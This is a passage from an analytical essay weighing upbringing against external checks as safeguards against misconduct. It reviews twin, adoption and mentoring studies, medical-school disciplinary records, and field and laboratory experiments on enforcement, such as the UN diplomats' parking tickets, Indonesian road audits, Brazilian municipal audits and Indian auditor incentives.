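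Adoption studies also separate the influence of genes from that of the home, by looking at children who inherited their genes from one set of parents and were raised by another.

Rhee and Waldman (2002), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Antisocial Behavior*, combined 51 twin and adoption studies. They attributed 41% of the variation in antisocial behavior to genes, 16% to the shared environment and 43% to the nonshared environment. Burt (2009) examined 490 studies to test the common view that the shared environment has almost no influence. According to the summary in *Relative Influence of Genetics and Shared Environment on Child Mental Health Symptoms*, Burt found that genes contributed most to problems in childhood and adolescence, followed by the nonshared environment and then the shared environment, whose small contribution may be partly an artefact of the methods. Estimates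 vary. *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage as independent predictors*, an adoption study, puts genes at about 50% and the shared environment at about 20%. A 2010 meta-analysis by Ferguson, cited in *Unraveling the Genetic Etiology of Adult Antisocial Behavior*, put genes at 56%.

If the 16% figure is right, the council's file would predict conduct less well than the council might hope. A perfect measure of everything siblings share at home would correlate with their conduct at 0.4, the square root of 0.16, and any real file would be far from perfect. The file might do somewhat better than that because facts about the parents also carry information about genes, and the council needn't separate genetic influence from upbringing. But Rhee and Waldman found that both influences were weaker when adoption studies compared children with parents than when they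 compared siblings, and the council would be judging applicants by their parents.

Some critics reject the whole method. *Genetics and Antisocial Behavior*, a commentary on Rhee and Waldman, argues that twin and adoption studies don't support a conclusion in favour of genes because environmental influences confound them. For example, if parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the formulas count some of the effect of that treatment as genetic, and the true figure for the environment is higher than 16%.

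### Why a small share doesn't make parents powerless

The 16% attributed to shared environment can understate parents' influence, because shared environment includes only what makes siblings alike. If a father is harsh with one daughter and gentle with the other, the effects of his harshness count as nonshared. Mothers seem to treat even identical twins differently. *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health* reports that the warmth mothers expressed about one twin at age 10 correlated at only 0.65 with the warmth they expressed about the other, and the correlation for negativity was 0.31. The same strictness can also make one child careful and another rebellious, and that effect counts as nonshared too.

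The percentages also measure differences between people, so they leave out the effect of anything everyone shares. If every family in a town teaches its children not to steal, that teaching accounts for none of the variation in theft among the children, even if most of them would steal without it. Upbringing could therefore produce most of a society's honesty, and asking applicants about theirs would still reveal very little. Patients may be able to ignore their surgeon's childhood only because most surgeons had a decent one, which is a serious point in favour of the rival view.

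More direct evidence on parenting is mixed. *Disentangling shared and unique effects of parenting on psychopathology* found evidence of an environmental effect of parenting among adoptees in middle and late childhood, but not among twins in adolescence. Hostile parenting was more consistently linked to children's problems than lack of warmth was, although the parents themselves reported on both their parenting and their children. *Associations between conduct problems in childhood and adverse outcomes in emerging adulthood* found that, among Swedish twins, the shared environment tended to contribute more than genes to the link between childhood conduct problems and violent crime in early adulthood.

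It isn't clear how far these findings apply to a corrupt clerk, who breaks rules without being aggressive. *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior* (2023) cites heritability estimates of 65% for aggressive behaviour and 48% for rule-breaking without aggression. The genetic correlation between the two is only 0.38, so a family history of violence would be weak evidence about fraud. The council also cares about conduct in one place, the office. *Etiology of Pervasive Versus Situational Antisocial Behaviors* found that the nonshared environment had a stronger influence on children who behaved badly only in some settings than on those who behaved badly everywhere. A childhood file would be least useful to the council for judging people who behave badly only in some settings.

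### Changing childhoods at random

Trials avoid the problem of shared genes, because chance decides which children get the new environment. *The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2020) tested a German programme that gives primary-school children a volunteer mentor for a year. According to a 2018 working paper by Kosse and colleagues, the researchers wrote to families in Bonn and Cologne with children aged about seven to nine, and found 590 willing families that had a low income, little education or only one parent at home. They offered a mentor to 212 of these, chosen at random, and kept the other 378 as a control group. Mentor and child spent about 92 hours together over the year, and the programme cost roughly 1,000 euros per child.

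The researchers measured "prosociality", or regard for other people, by combining how much the children gave away in games where they could have kept everything, their answers to three questions about trust, and their mothers' ratings of their day-to-day behavior. Children whose families got the offer scored 27.3% of a standard deviation higher than the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, a random child from the mentoring group would outscore a random child from the control group about 58% of the time, instead of 50%. The increase closed the gap with children from better-off families, and the effect was still there two years later.

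All the families in the sample wanted a mentor, and about 15% of them dropped out before the first follow-up. Mothers knew whether their child had a mentor, which could have biased their ratings but not the children's own choices in the games. The study is good evidence that a year of kind attention can change a child's character, but not that the change lasts into adulthood.

In the early 1960s, researchers on the Perry Preschool project in the US divided 123 disadvantaged children between an enriched preschool programme and a control group, then followed them into adulthood. According to HighScope, the organisation behind the programme, 36% of the preschool group had five or more arrests by the age of 40, compared with 55% of the control group. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site for rating such programmes, also reports fewer lifetime convictions in the preschool group, but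 no significant effect on lifetime earnings.

A difference of 19 percentage points is very large for a nursery school programme. But the trial was small, and *Perry Preschool Project evidence summary* notes that the researchers did not always follow random assignment and were closely involved in running the programme, so ordinary classrooms might not get the same results. Heckman and Karapakula, in *The Perry Preschoolers at Late Midlife*, answered part of this criticism by using conservative statistical tests, and still found long-term effects on crime and other outcomes, especially for men. Better home environments and stronger attachment to parents seemed to be an important source of the benefits, which suggests the programme worked partly by changing upbringing at home.

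Even so, preschool attendance would be a poor predictor of any one participant's adult conduct. More than a third of the preschool group had five or more arrests, and 45% of the control group had fewer than five. The children also came from a group with very high arrest rates, so the trial provides little evidence about the ordinary differences in upbringing between applicants for a council job.

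Character lessons in school have a weaker record. *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010), a report from the Institute of Education Sciences, evaluated seven American programmes. Researchers followed 6,660 pupils at 84 schools from the third to the fifth grade (roughly ages 8 to 11) and measured their social and emotional development, behaviour, schoolwork and views of the school. The report found no evidence that the programmes, taken together, improved these outcomes.

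However, the control schools already taught character as part of their normal practice, so the trial compared more character education with somewhat less. Massetti, an investigator on the study, told On Board that schools in Buffalo used common strategies whether or not they were in the programme (*Study questions effectiveness of character education*, 2010). She also stressed that the findings covered seven specific programmes in specific settings and needed replication. The result is a reason to doubt that an extra programme does much, but it can't show what would happen to children who received no character education.

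Kosse and colleagues mention an earlier childhood intervention that Joan McCord found in 1978 to have had harmful long-run effects. An upbringing can evidently do harm even when the people responsible for it mean well.

### Records from training

Employers seldom have records of a person's childhood, but they often have records from training. These describe the person's conduct rather than their upbringing. Because that conduct reflects the combined effects of family, school, genes and luck by the time someone is in their twenties, it ought to be a better guide to later conduct than a childhood history.

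*Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared the student files of 235 American doctors whom state medical boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with those of 469 undisciplined doctors from the same three schools and about the same graduation years. The people who extracted the data didn't know which doctors had been disciplined. The files of 39.1% of the disciplined doctors and 19.2% of the others recorded unprofessional behaviour. Adjusted for sex, grades, test scores and specialty, the odds ratio was 3.0, with a confidence interval of 1.9 to 4.8.

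Severe irresponsibility in training, such as repeatedly missing clinic or failing to follow up on patients' care, had an odds ratio of 8.5 for later discipline. That figure is based on only 24 people, 20 of whom were disciplined, and its confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 40. Poor grades in the first two years and low admission test scores had much weaker links to later discipline. Conduct in training therefore provides information about character that exam results miss, but 61% of the disciplined doctors had no record of poor conduct in training.

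LeBlanc (2007), in *Early Evidence of Unprofessional Behavior Found in Medical Student Records*, warned readers not to reverse the finding and conclude that badly behaved students are three times as likely to face discipline later. This warning goes a little too far, since an odds ratio of 3 does mean roughly three times the risk when an outcome is rare. But a study of this design can't measure the risk itself, because the researchers chose how many disciplined doctors to include. Discipline is rare, so even students with three times the risk are unlikely to face it.

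Suppose that 10,000 people graduate from medical school and 1,000 of them have an early warning on file. Later, 3% of those with a warning commit a serious offence, compared with 1% of the other 9,000.

| Student record | Graduates | Later offend | Never offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |
| Clean | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| Total | 10,000 | 120 | 9,880 |

People with a warning are three times as likely to offend as people without one, but 97% of them never do, and three quarters of the offenders had clean records. If the schools expelled everyone with a warning, they would prevent 30 offences and end the careers of 970 people who would have done nothing wrong, about 32 for each offender. The offence rate among doctors would fall only from 1.2% to 1%.

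Suppose that hospital inspections halve offending among the doctors inspected. Inspecting all 10,000 would prevent 60 offences, twice as many as the expulsions, and nobody would lose a career for something they hadn't done. If there were only enough inspectors for 1,000 doctors, they should inspect those with warnings, which would prevent 15 offences instead of 5. Knowledge of character is more useful here for deciding whom to check than for replacing checks. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* similarly proposes that medical boards collect disciplinary records from training so that they can monitor riskier doctors more closely.

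The real figures are, if anything, less favourable to early warnings. *Performance during Internal Medicine Residency Training and Subsequent Disciplinary Action* (Papadakis, Arnold and colleagues, 2008) followed 66,171 American doctors who had trained in internal medicine, so this time the absolute risks are available. Supervisors had given 3,184 of them a low professionalism rating at some point in training. Boards later disciplined 68 of these (2.1%), compared with 570 of the other 62,987 (0.9%), so 89% of the disciplined doctors had never had a low rating. The ratings were more informative at the extremes, where the risk was 4.0% for the lowest score and 0.5% for the highest.

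These numbers may understate the value of selection, because a selection system that works well leaves a group of people who are hard to tell apart. The 2008 study left out doctors who never gained their specialist certificate, and trainees needed satisfactory final ratings to sit the exam. The 2005 study looked only at graduates. Medical schools and hospitals had therefore already removed some of the worst candidates, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved as doctors.

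Medical boards also see only part of what doctors do. In the 2008 study, boards disciplined 138 doctors for failing to meet educational requirements, the most common ground, and 31 for sexual misconduct. If a charming doctor can avoid both a bad rating and a complaint, an employer can learn very little from his clean record. The case for acting on a warning also depends on the job. A hospital with 20 equally skilled applicants for one post loses almost nothing by turning down the one with a warning, though this may be unfair to him.

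### Honesty and the country people grow up in

Each of these studies compares people within one society, where everyone lives under much the same institutions. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, compared societies by running the same experiment with 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student sat alone in a cubicle, rolled a die in a cup twice and reported the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, adjusted for local prices, and a 6 earned nothing. Nobody else could see the die, so students could lie without risk of punishment.

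Honest students would claim 2.5 units on average. Students from countries that scored low on an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud claimed 3.17 units on average, and students from countries that scored high claimed 3.53. The second figure is close to the 3.47 that would result if everyone reported the better of their two rolls. Cheating in this way lets people go on thinking of themselves as fairly honest.

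The experiment can estimate how common honesty is in a group, but it can't identify individual liars. Hardly anyone would lie to earn nothing, so students who report a 6 are almost certainly honest. An honest student rolls a 6 a sixth of the time, so multiplying the share of reported 6s by six gives the share of fully honest students. That share ranged from 4.3% to 87% across the groups and was lower in countries with more rule-breaking. The share who claimed the maximum averaged about 16% and had no relation to the index. Hume's knaves seem to exist in every country, but countries differ in how far everyone else is willing to bend a rule.

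Gächter and Schulz used an index from 2003, at least eight years before the experiments, when the students were too young to have influenced it. They found the same pattern with a measure of how far institutions constrained rulers in the 1890s, before the students' parents were born. They suggest several ways weak institutions could affect honesty. For example, people may copy politicians who cheat, and parents in a corrupt society may recommend dishonesty to their children as the way to succeed.

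The evidence is correlational. Students from more individualist countries also cheated less, and Gächter and Schulz think that culture and institutions both play a part and shape each other. Students' behavior in a cubicle may not show how officials would handle a budget, although diplomats who could ignore parking fines abroad provide a comparable test outside the laboratory. The gap between the two groups of countries, 0.36 units, is less than a quarter of a standard deviation, so an employer could infer very little about an applicant's honesty from her nationality.

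If Gächter and Schulz are right about the cause, though, checks also shape upbringing. In the example of the clerk and her kickback, m (the moral cost of cheating) would depend partly on how large pF (the expected penalty) was when she was growing up. Punishing corruption would then deter people now and also make the next generation less willing to cheat. The benefits of checks would also be easy to underestimate. If a government relaxed its audits, corruption might not rise for years, because its officials had grown up under the old audits, and the harm might appear only when their successors took over.

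## Field experiments: what officials do when enforcement changes

Gächter and Schulz's students could lie about a die roll without any risk of punishment. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York could park illegally with almost as little risk until late 2002, when the city gained a way to punish them. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the diplomats' parking tickets to compare how the same group of officials behaved with and without enforcement.

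### Diplomats and parking tickets

Traffic officers in New York could ticket diplomats' cars, but diplomatic immunity meant nobody could make the diplomats pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million. About 1,700 diplomats from 149 countries were working in the city when the period began. Most of their missions were within a mile of the UN, so they competed for the same scarce parking spaces. The most common offence, 43% of the total, was stopping in a loading zone, which usually meant blocking a driveway or the entrance to a business.

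Diplomats from Kuwait averaged 249 unpaid tickets each a year and those from Egypt 141, while those from Norway, Sweden and Canada had almost none. Diplomats from countries that experts and investors considered more corrupt tended to have more tickets. In Fisman and Miguel's statistical model, a mission with Norway's corruption score would have about 80% fewer tickets than one with Nigeria's. Neither national income nor officials' pay at home explained the pattern. It also held for tickets issued late at night and more than five blocks from the UN, when few diplomats can have been on official business.

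Diplomats faced no penalty for parking illegally, so the expected cost (pF in the clerk's inequality) was zero, and the simplest economic model predicts that every diplomat would park wherever he liked. The Norwegians held back for some reason other than New York's parking law.

In October 2002, the US State Department let New York City take the diplomatic plates off any car with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city punished 30 countries as a warning to the rest. Unpaid violations fell by about 98%. The average mission went from 196 unpaid tickets a year to fewer than four, and Egypt's went from 141 a year per diplomat to one per diplomat every three years. The fall was immediate, so governments sending better-behaved people can't explain it. Violations still fell by about 97% when Fisman and Miguel counted paid tickets as well, so diplomats were parking illegally less often, not just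 paying more of their tickets.

They judge that enforcement had a larger effect here than cultural differences did. The gap is wider than the percentages suggest, because an 80% reduction divides the number of tickets by five, while a 98% reduction divides it by fifty.

The comparison slightly favours enforcement over culture, though. The city went from no enforcement to a credible penalty for a visible offence, about as big a change as any government could make. Corruption surveys also measure only roughly what people learn at home about rules, and a rough measure usually makes a cause look weaker than it is.

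Culture still mattered after the crackdown. Fisman and Miguel found that diplomats from corrupt countries got proportionally as many extra tickets as before, although their estimate is imprecise. Suppose diplomats from one country each collected 50 tickets a year and those from another collected 10. After a 98% fall, they would collect 1 and 0.2. The first group would still get five times as many tickets, but too few for most people in New York to notice.

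Sentiment may have mattered too. Tickets had already dropped after the attacks of September 2001, before the city gained its new power. Missions from countries that received American economic aid also had about half as many tickets as otherwise similar missions. Fisman and Miguel suggest goodwill explains this, but a government that depends on aid also has a reason not to annoy the donor.

Unpaid tickets became more frequent the longer a diplomat had lived in New York, although diplomats from corrupt countries might have been expected to pick up American habits and improve. The proportional rise was steepest among diplomats from low-corruption countries, who had started with very few, and nearly all of their increase came before the crackdown. Fisman and Miguel think that living in a city where breaking the rule went unpunished had partly weakened the norms these diplomats brought from home.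 This result is less certain than the others, because the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when they compared each diplomat only with his own earlier conduct. If they are right, people's good habits need some outside support, but laboratory experiments raise the worry that control can weaken good motives.

The well-behaved diplomats may also have feared consequences at home. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets for stories about diplomats and parking in New York and found only 25, few of which were about diplomats from the outlet's own country. A former city commissioner told them that missions rarely if ever punished staff for tickets. Diplomats who collected many tickets early on didn't leave New York any sooner than others. Fisman and Miguel concede that this evidence doesn't settle the matter. A Norwegian diplomat who believes his ministry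 would be appalled is under a check even if the ministry never acts, and his clean record would then owe less to his upbringing than it seems to.

### What parking can show about graver misconduct

A parking offence is unusually easy to detect because the car is left in the street, and the city recorded offences even while it could do nothing about them. The chance of detection, p, was therefore already substantial before 2002, and the crackdown mostly changed the penalty, F. Kickbacks don't leave that kind of record, so a government that raises the penalty for them without detecting more of them should expect much less than a 98% fall.

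The stakes are also low. A diplomat who parks legally loses a few minutes or the price of a garage, so the threat of losing his plates easily outweighs the temptation to park illegally. Only a far heavier threat would outweigh a bribe worth a year's salary.

Parking is also a poor test of conscience, because many people who would never steal will park in a loading zone. Fisman and Miguel found the same pattern for more harmful offences, such as blocking fire hydrants and double-parking on narrow streets. Even so, the diplomats' clean records are stronger evidence about character than their violations are. A diplomat who obeys a trivial rule he could break without penalty has probably absorbed a general habit of obeying rules, while an offender may still be honest with public money.

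A country's reputation for corruption was a weak guide to how its mission behaved. The raw correlation between a country's corruption rating and its tickets per diplomat was only about 0.18. Kuwait had the worst record despite a better-than-average rating, while Colombia and Ecuador had no unpaid tickets despite poor ratings. A landlord near the UN who used nationality to decide which diplomats to worry about would often have been wrong, like the council with its file of childhoods.

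### Auditing village roads

Theft from a building project is more serious than illegal parking and harder to detect. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme financed by a World Bank loan gave a typical village about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. A team elected by the villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. Its members could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived or for labour that neighbours had donated.

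Normally a village had a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages had received the money but before they started building, Olken told a randomly chosen group of them that an audit was certain. The auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

To measure the theft, he sent his own engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much material it contained. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Some sand always blows off the truck, so his team also built four short roads without corruption and measured how much material was lost. After allowing for these normal losses, he counted any spending a village claimed above the estimated cost as missing.

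In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. If audits did nothing, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. One method of analysis gave a statistically insignificant reduction of about five percentage points, but when Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other works alongside the road, every method gave a reduction of about nine points. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, because villages that had a visit during construction did no better than villages still waiting for theirs.

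Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. Villages whose paperwork the auditors rated higher also had less money missing by the engineers' measurements, so the auditors weren't simply corrupt. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural lapses that didn't prove theft, such as a ledger out of order, a missing receipt, or a purchase without written bids. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary of the trial, notes that the auditors had enough evidence to prosecute in very few cases, if any.

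Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100%, but the chance that a thief would be punished probably stayed low. Audits had a larger effect among village heads who had to stand for re-election within two years. He estimated that missing spending would fall to about 6% in audited villages with such a head. An audit can embarrass a village head without proving anything against him, and the embarrassment does him more harm when he needs votes.

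Some of the misconduct may also have shifted to hiring. The auditors inspected the accounts and the road but didn't ask who had got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are big differences, since only 30% of all households had such work. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of shift when a check covers only part of a job.

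Project heads who expected an audit may have hired relatives because they wanted workers they could rely on. Olken doubts this innocent explanation, because audits didn't significantly increase hiring of other well-connected villagers and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He leaves the question open, however. Even if the hiring was nepotism, the village gained something, since the relatives at least did some work for their pay.

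### When villagers do the watching

Many development agencies hoped that villagers would monitor spending better than auditors from the capital, because the villagers have to use the road. Olken tested this in the same trial. The team had to account for its spending at three public meetings, but Javanese custom considers it rude to attend uninvited, and the village head normally chose whom to invite. In some villages, again chosen at random, Olken's staff sent 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In others, they added an anonymous comment form and read out a summary of the replies.

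Attendance rose by about 40% with the invitations alone, and villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. The invitations reduced the theft of wages by at least 14 points but made no difference to the theft of materials, which cost far more. Olken's explanation is that a labourer who goes to a meeting to recover his own pay keeps all of it, while a villager who exposes a missing truckload of rocks shares the benefit with everybody but is the only one who makes an enemy.

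Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, a reanalysis of Olken's data, argue that this average conceals a success. They separated the villages with a promised audit from those without one. They also concentrated on villages where schoolchildren had carried the invitations home, because village heads could steer the other invitations to their friends. The average share of spending that was missing in each group was:

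| | No promised audit | Promised audit |
|---|---|---|
| No extra invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Audits and invitations each cut the missing money by about a third when used alone, and using both together did no better. Gonzalez and colleagues think villagers who expected an audit saw less point in speaking up, and the meeting records offer some support for this. In villages without an audit, invitations led people to raise more problems and made the meeting more likely to take serious action, such as replacing a supplier, but in audited villages they had almost no effect on either. Attendance and the number of ordinary villagers who spoke followed the same pattern, though those differences between audited and unaudited villages weren't statistically significant. Invitations without an audit did not lead to extra jobs for officials' relatives.

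The reanalysis deserves some caution because it splits a modest sample into small groups, using divisions that Olken didn't emphasise when he reported the trial. If it is right, though, guards can make each other less effective without colluding. The earlier calculation with three guards who might take bribes assumed that each watches as hard as he would alone. A guard who trusts the others may watch less, and an organisation that judges its protection by the number of safeguards will then overestimate it.

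### Mayors, voters and prosecutors in Brazil

Re-election seemed to make the audits in Java more effective, and a Brazilian programme allows a closer look at both re-election and audits. In 2003, the federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how each had used its federal money. Mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the early audits to compare mayors who could stand again with mayors who couldn't.

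First-term mayors stole a 27% smaller share of money than second-term mayors. In a municipality with the average $2 million in federal funding, a second-term mayor took about $55,000 more. A mayor who can't run again has less to lose, which is the last-period problem from the algebra of keeping a job.

The mayors were not randomly assigned to first or second terms, however. A second-term mayor has won twice, so he may be better at stealing, either because he is more capable or because he has had longer to learn. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared places where the previous mayor had barely won re-election with places where he had barely lost, and the difference remained. It also remained when they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and with first-term mayors who had as much political experience. They can't rule out learning entirely, but learning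 alone wouldn't explain why the gap was wider where elections were competitive. Nor would it explain why there was no gap for violations that voters can hardly see, which suggests that voters, like auditors, mainly discourage the misconduct they notice.

In places with a public prosecutor, first- and second-term mayors behaved much alike. That makes sense if prosecution and elections are substitutes, since a mayor who already fears prison needs less deterrence from an election. In Java, by contrast, the auditors supplied information but could seldom punish anyone, so elections supplied the penalty. Ferraz and Finan also found little difference between the two groups of mayors in places with local media, which is more puzzling because voters need news to punish a corrupt mayor. Mayors may fear publicity for reasons besides elections.

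Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied how an audit affects later conduct. By 2015 the lottery had reached 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. Within each lottery, they compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. The previously audited municipalities had about 8% fewer acts of corruption, but ordinary mismanagement, such as badly stored medicines or incomplete forms, wasn't noticeably lower. The theory of deterrence would predict this difference, since it is easier for a mayor to stop stealing than to become competent.

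The 8% reduction measures only the effect of having been audited, so it isn't directly comparable to Olken's 30%. All the municipalities in a lottery faced the same chance of being drawn, so comparing them leaves out any effect that the prospect of an audit had on all of them. Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment closer to Olken's, in which the comptroller's office warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The warning raised their chance of being audited by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases that involved waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

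Avis and colleagues think past audits matter, even though the next lottery is random, because mayors don't know how many lotteries the federal budget will pay for and judge the risk of an audit from what they have seen. Mayors also seemed to learn from their neighbours if news could reach them. Each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5% less corruption in towns with an AM radio station and 10.4% less in towns with local television, but with no difference in towns with neither. According to one activist's blog, when the radio announced the arrest of Satubinha's mayor, the mayor of a nearby town left in a small aeroplane.

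Mayors had some reason to fear an audit. It raised the likelihood of later legal action, meaning a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, by about 20%, largely in places that had a judicial district. A convicted mayor can't run for office for at least five years. Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of such legal consequences. That figure depends on their model of how mayors and voters reason, but the pattern of prosecutions also suggests that legal consequences mattered.

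Audits also helped voters to choose. EGAP's *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations* summarises an earlier study by Ferraz and Finan of audits around the 2004 elections. Mayors whose results came out before the vote were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be re-elected than those whose results came out later, though this difference could be due to chance. But among the mayors whose results came out before the vote, those with more violations were re-elected less often. An audit gives Fearon's voters better evidence of what a politician is like. It can therefore serve selection as well as sanction, although in Brazil the sanction seems to have done more to reduce corruption.

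### Who pays the inspector

All of this depends on inspectors reporting what they find. To encourage honest reporting, Brazil hires its auditors through a competitive examination, pays them high salaries for civil servants and sends them out in teams of 10 to 15. The head office randomly selects the projects they inspect, so a mayor can't easily know whom to bribe or for what. By contrast, in many markets, including those for company audits and credit ratings, the firm under inspection chooses and pays the inspector.

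From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who took readings three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. But a factory could often buy a report for less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

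In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change auditors' incentives at a random half of 473 factories. They assigned each of these factories an auditor, so that factories couldn't choose their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of honest work. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

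Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings were just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Once the regulator had better information, the factories' pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

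Many of the auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. Their upbringing can't explain the difference, since it was the same in both cases. This is strong evidence that an inspector's honesty can depend on who pays him and whether anyone repeats his measurements. It doesn't show that every auditor would lie under the old rules. Most audits under those rules did not contain a false pass, though some of those factories may have met the standard anyway.

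The trial can't show which of the changes mattered, because the factories got all of them together. A government that could afford only one, say the random repeat readings, wouldn't know how much of the benefit to expect. The trial also didn't remove the need to trust whoever does the checking. Duflo and colleagues had to trust the engineers who repeated the readings, and the regulator had to want the truth. But the new rules shortened the list of people whose honesty mattered and made sure that none of them depended on a factory for their income.

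### A check that its own managers undid

Nurses at government health posts in Udaipur, Rajasthan, India, were often absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) reports an experiment in which a charity recorded whether nurses were at work and the government punished the worst offenders. The scheme was extremely effective at first. The nurses responded to the threat of losing money, much as the diplomats did to the threat of losing their license plates.

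After a few months, the local health administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which an absence didn't count. Eighteen months after it started, the scheme had no effect. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the administration had undermined it. Even perfect records from the charity would have made no difference, because officials who didn't much care whether nurses came to work decided what counted as an absence.

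Cases like Udaipur give the rival view its best support. In New York and Gujarat, the people in charge wanted the rule to work, and the experiments varied how they enforced it. The administrators in Udaipur lacked that desire, and no penalty for nurses could create it. A penalty for the administrators might have, if somebody above them had cared enough to impose one. Patients didn't put much pressure on them either. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* reports that even while the scheme was keeping nurses at their posts, no more people came for treatment. At any given time a post was seeing fewer than one patient on average, so an administrator might reasonably have questioned the purpose of making nurses attend.

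J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, draws a narrower lesson: supervisors should have no say in how or whether the incentives apply. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) describes a scheme for Indian teachers that came close to this. Cameras recorded attendance every day, and a formula set pay from the record. Absence fell by 21 percentage points and the children's test scores rose. The two schemes differed in other ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that discretion ruined the nurses' scheme. The teachers' scheme also still depended on someone in charge of the schools continuing to want the teachers in the classroom, because a manager could decide to stop using the formula.

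## Laboratory experiments and surveys: control, motives and stated trust

Some of the Indian teachers in the camera scheme had presumably never missed a day, and they may have found the camera insulting. If the insult made them care less about teaching, the check weakened the motive it was meant to support, an effect economists call crowding out. Crowding out is a more awkward problem for checks than the collapse of the nurses' scheme in Udaipur, because it could happen even if every supervisor did his job.

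A weak check can be worse than none if it crowds out the motive to be honest. In the clerk's inequality, crowding out means that m, the guilt that deters cheating, depends on the checks. Suppose a kickback is worth 10 and a clerk's guilt would offset 11, so she stays honest without audits. The council then introduces audits with an expected penalty of 3, and she resents them so much that her guilt drops to 6. Guilt and penalty now add up to 9, so she takes the kickback. If the expected penalty were 7, they would add up to 13 and she would be honest again, but the council would now depend on its auditors.

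### Setting a minimum

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld looked for this effect in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their experiment, an agent had 120 points, worth real money, and could pass any number of them to a principal, who received double the number passed. The principal could leave the agent free to choose or impose a minimum. A selfish agent would pass nothing if free and exactly the minimum if controlled, so the principal would earn more from such an agent by imposing a minimum.

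On average, imposing a minimum didn't make agents pass more. When the minimum was 5 points, agents passed about 25 if the principal left them free and about 12 if the principal imposed it. When the minimum was 20, they passed about 27 and 25, so the loss almost disappeared. Falk and Kosfeld thought that agents gave less because they felt distrusted. Most principals left their agents free, which suggests that they expected agents to react in roughly this way.

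Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran the versions with low and medium minimums four more times, with 476 people. They too found hidden costs, but these usually cancelled little of the benefit of control. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*, classes the outcome as mixed, which seems fair because the resentment showed up again but did much less damage.

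Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave people Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which asked how motivated they would be in various imaginary jobs. The answers did resemble the original ones. To investigate the mismatch, the researchers had another 228 people play the game for a flat fee, so their choices had no effect on their pay. Hidden costs now clearly outweighed the benefits of control. One possible reason is that being generous doesn't reduce agents' pay under a flat fee, so they have plenty of generosity to withdraw when a principal annoys them. Whatever the reason, employees who say that monitoring would ruin their motivation may be overestimating how much it would change their work.

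The effect of control also depends on how it is imposed and by whom. In later laboratory games, a minimum often did no harm when both sides had agreed on it, and did none when it bound both parties. Surgeons may therefore resent revalidation less than Falk and Kosfeld's agents resented the minimum, because every surgeon goes through it. The economist Bruno Frey also expected monitoring to backfire less when employer and employee are remote from each other, presumably because they have less of a relationship to spoil. The same reasoning would apply to a national regulator, which is remote from the surgeons it monitors.

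These games measure generosity, and an agent who passes only the minimum has broken no rule. They are therefore better evidence about a surgeon who stops staying late to reassure patients than about one who operates drunk. A hospital could lose much of this generosity without noticing, because nobody records it.

### Late parents in Haifa

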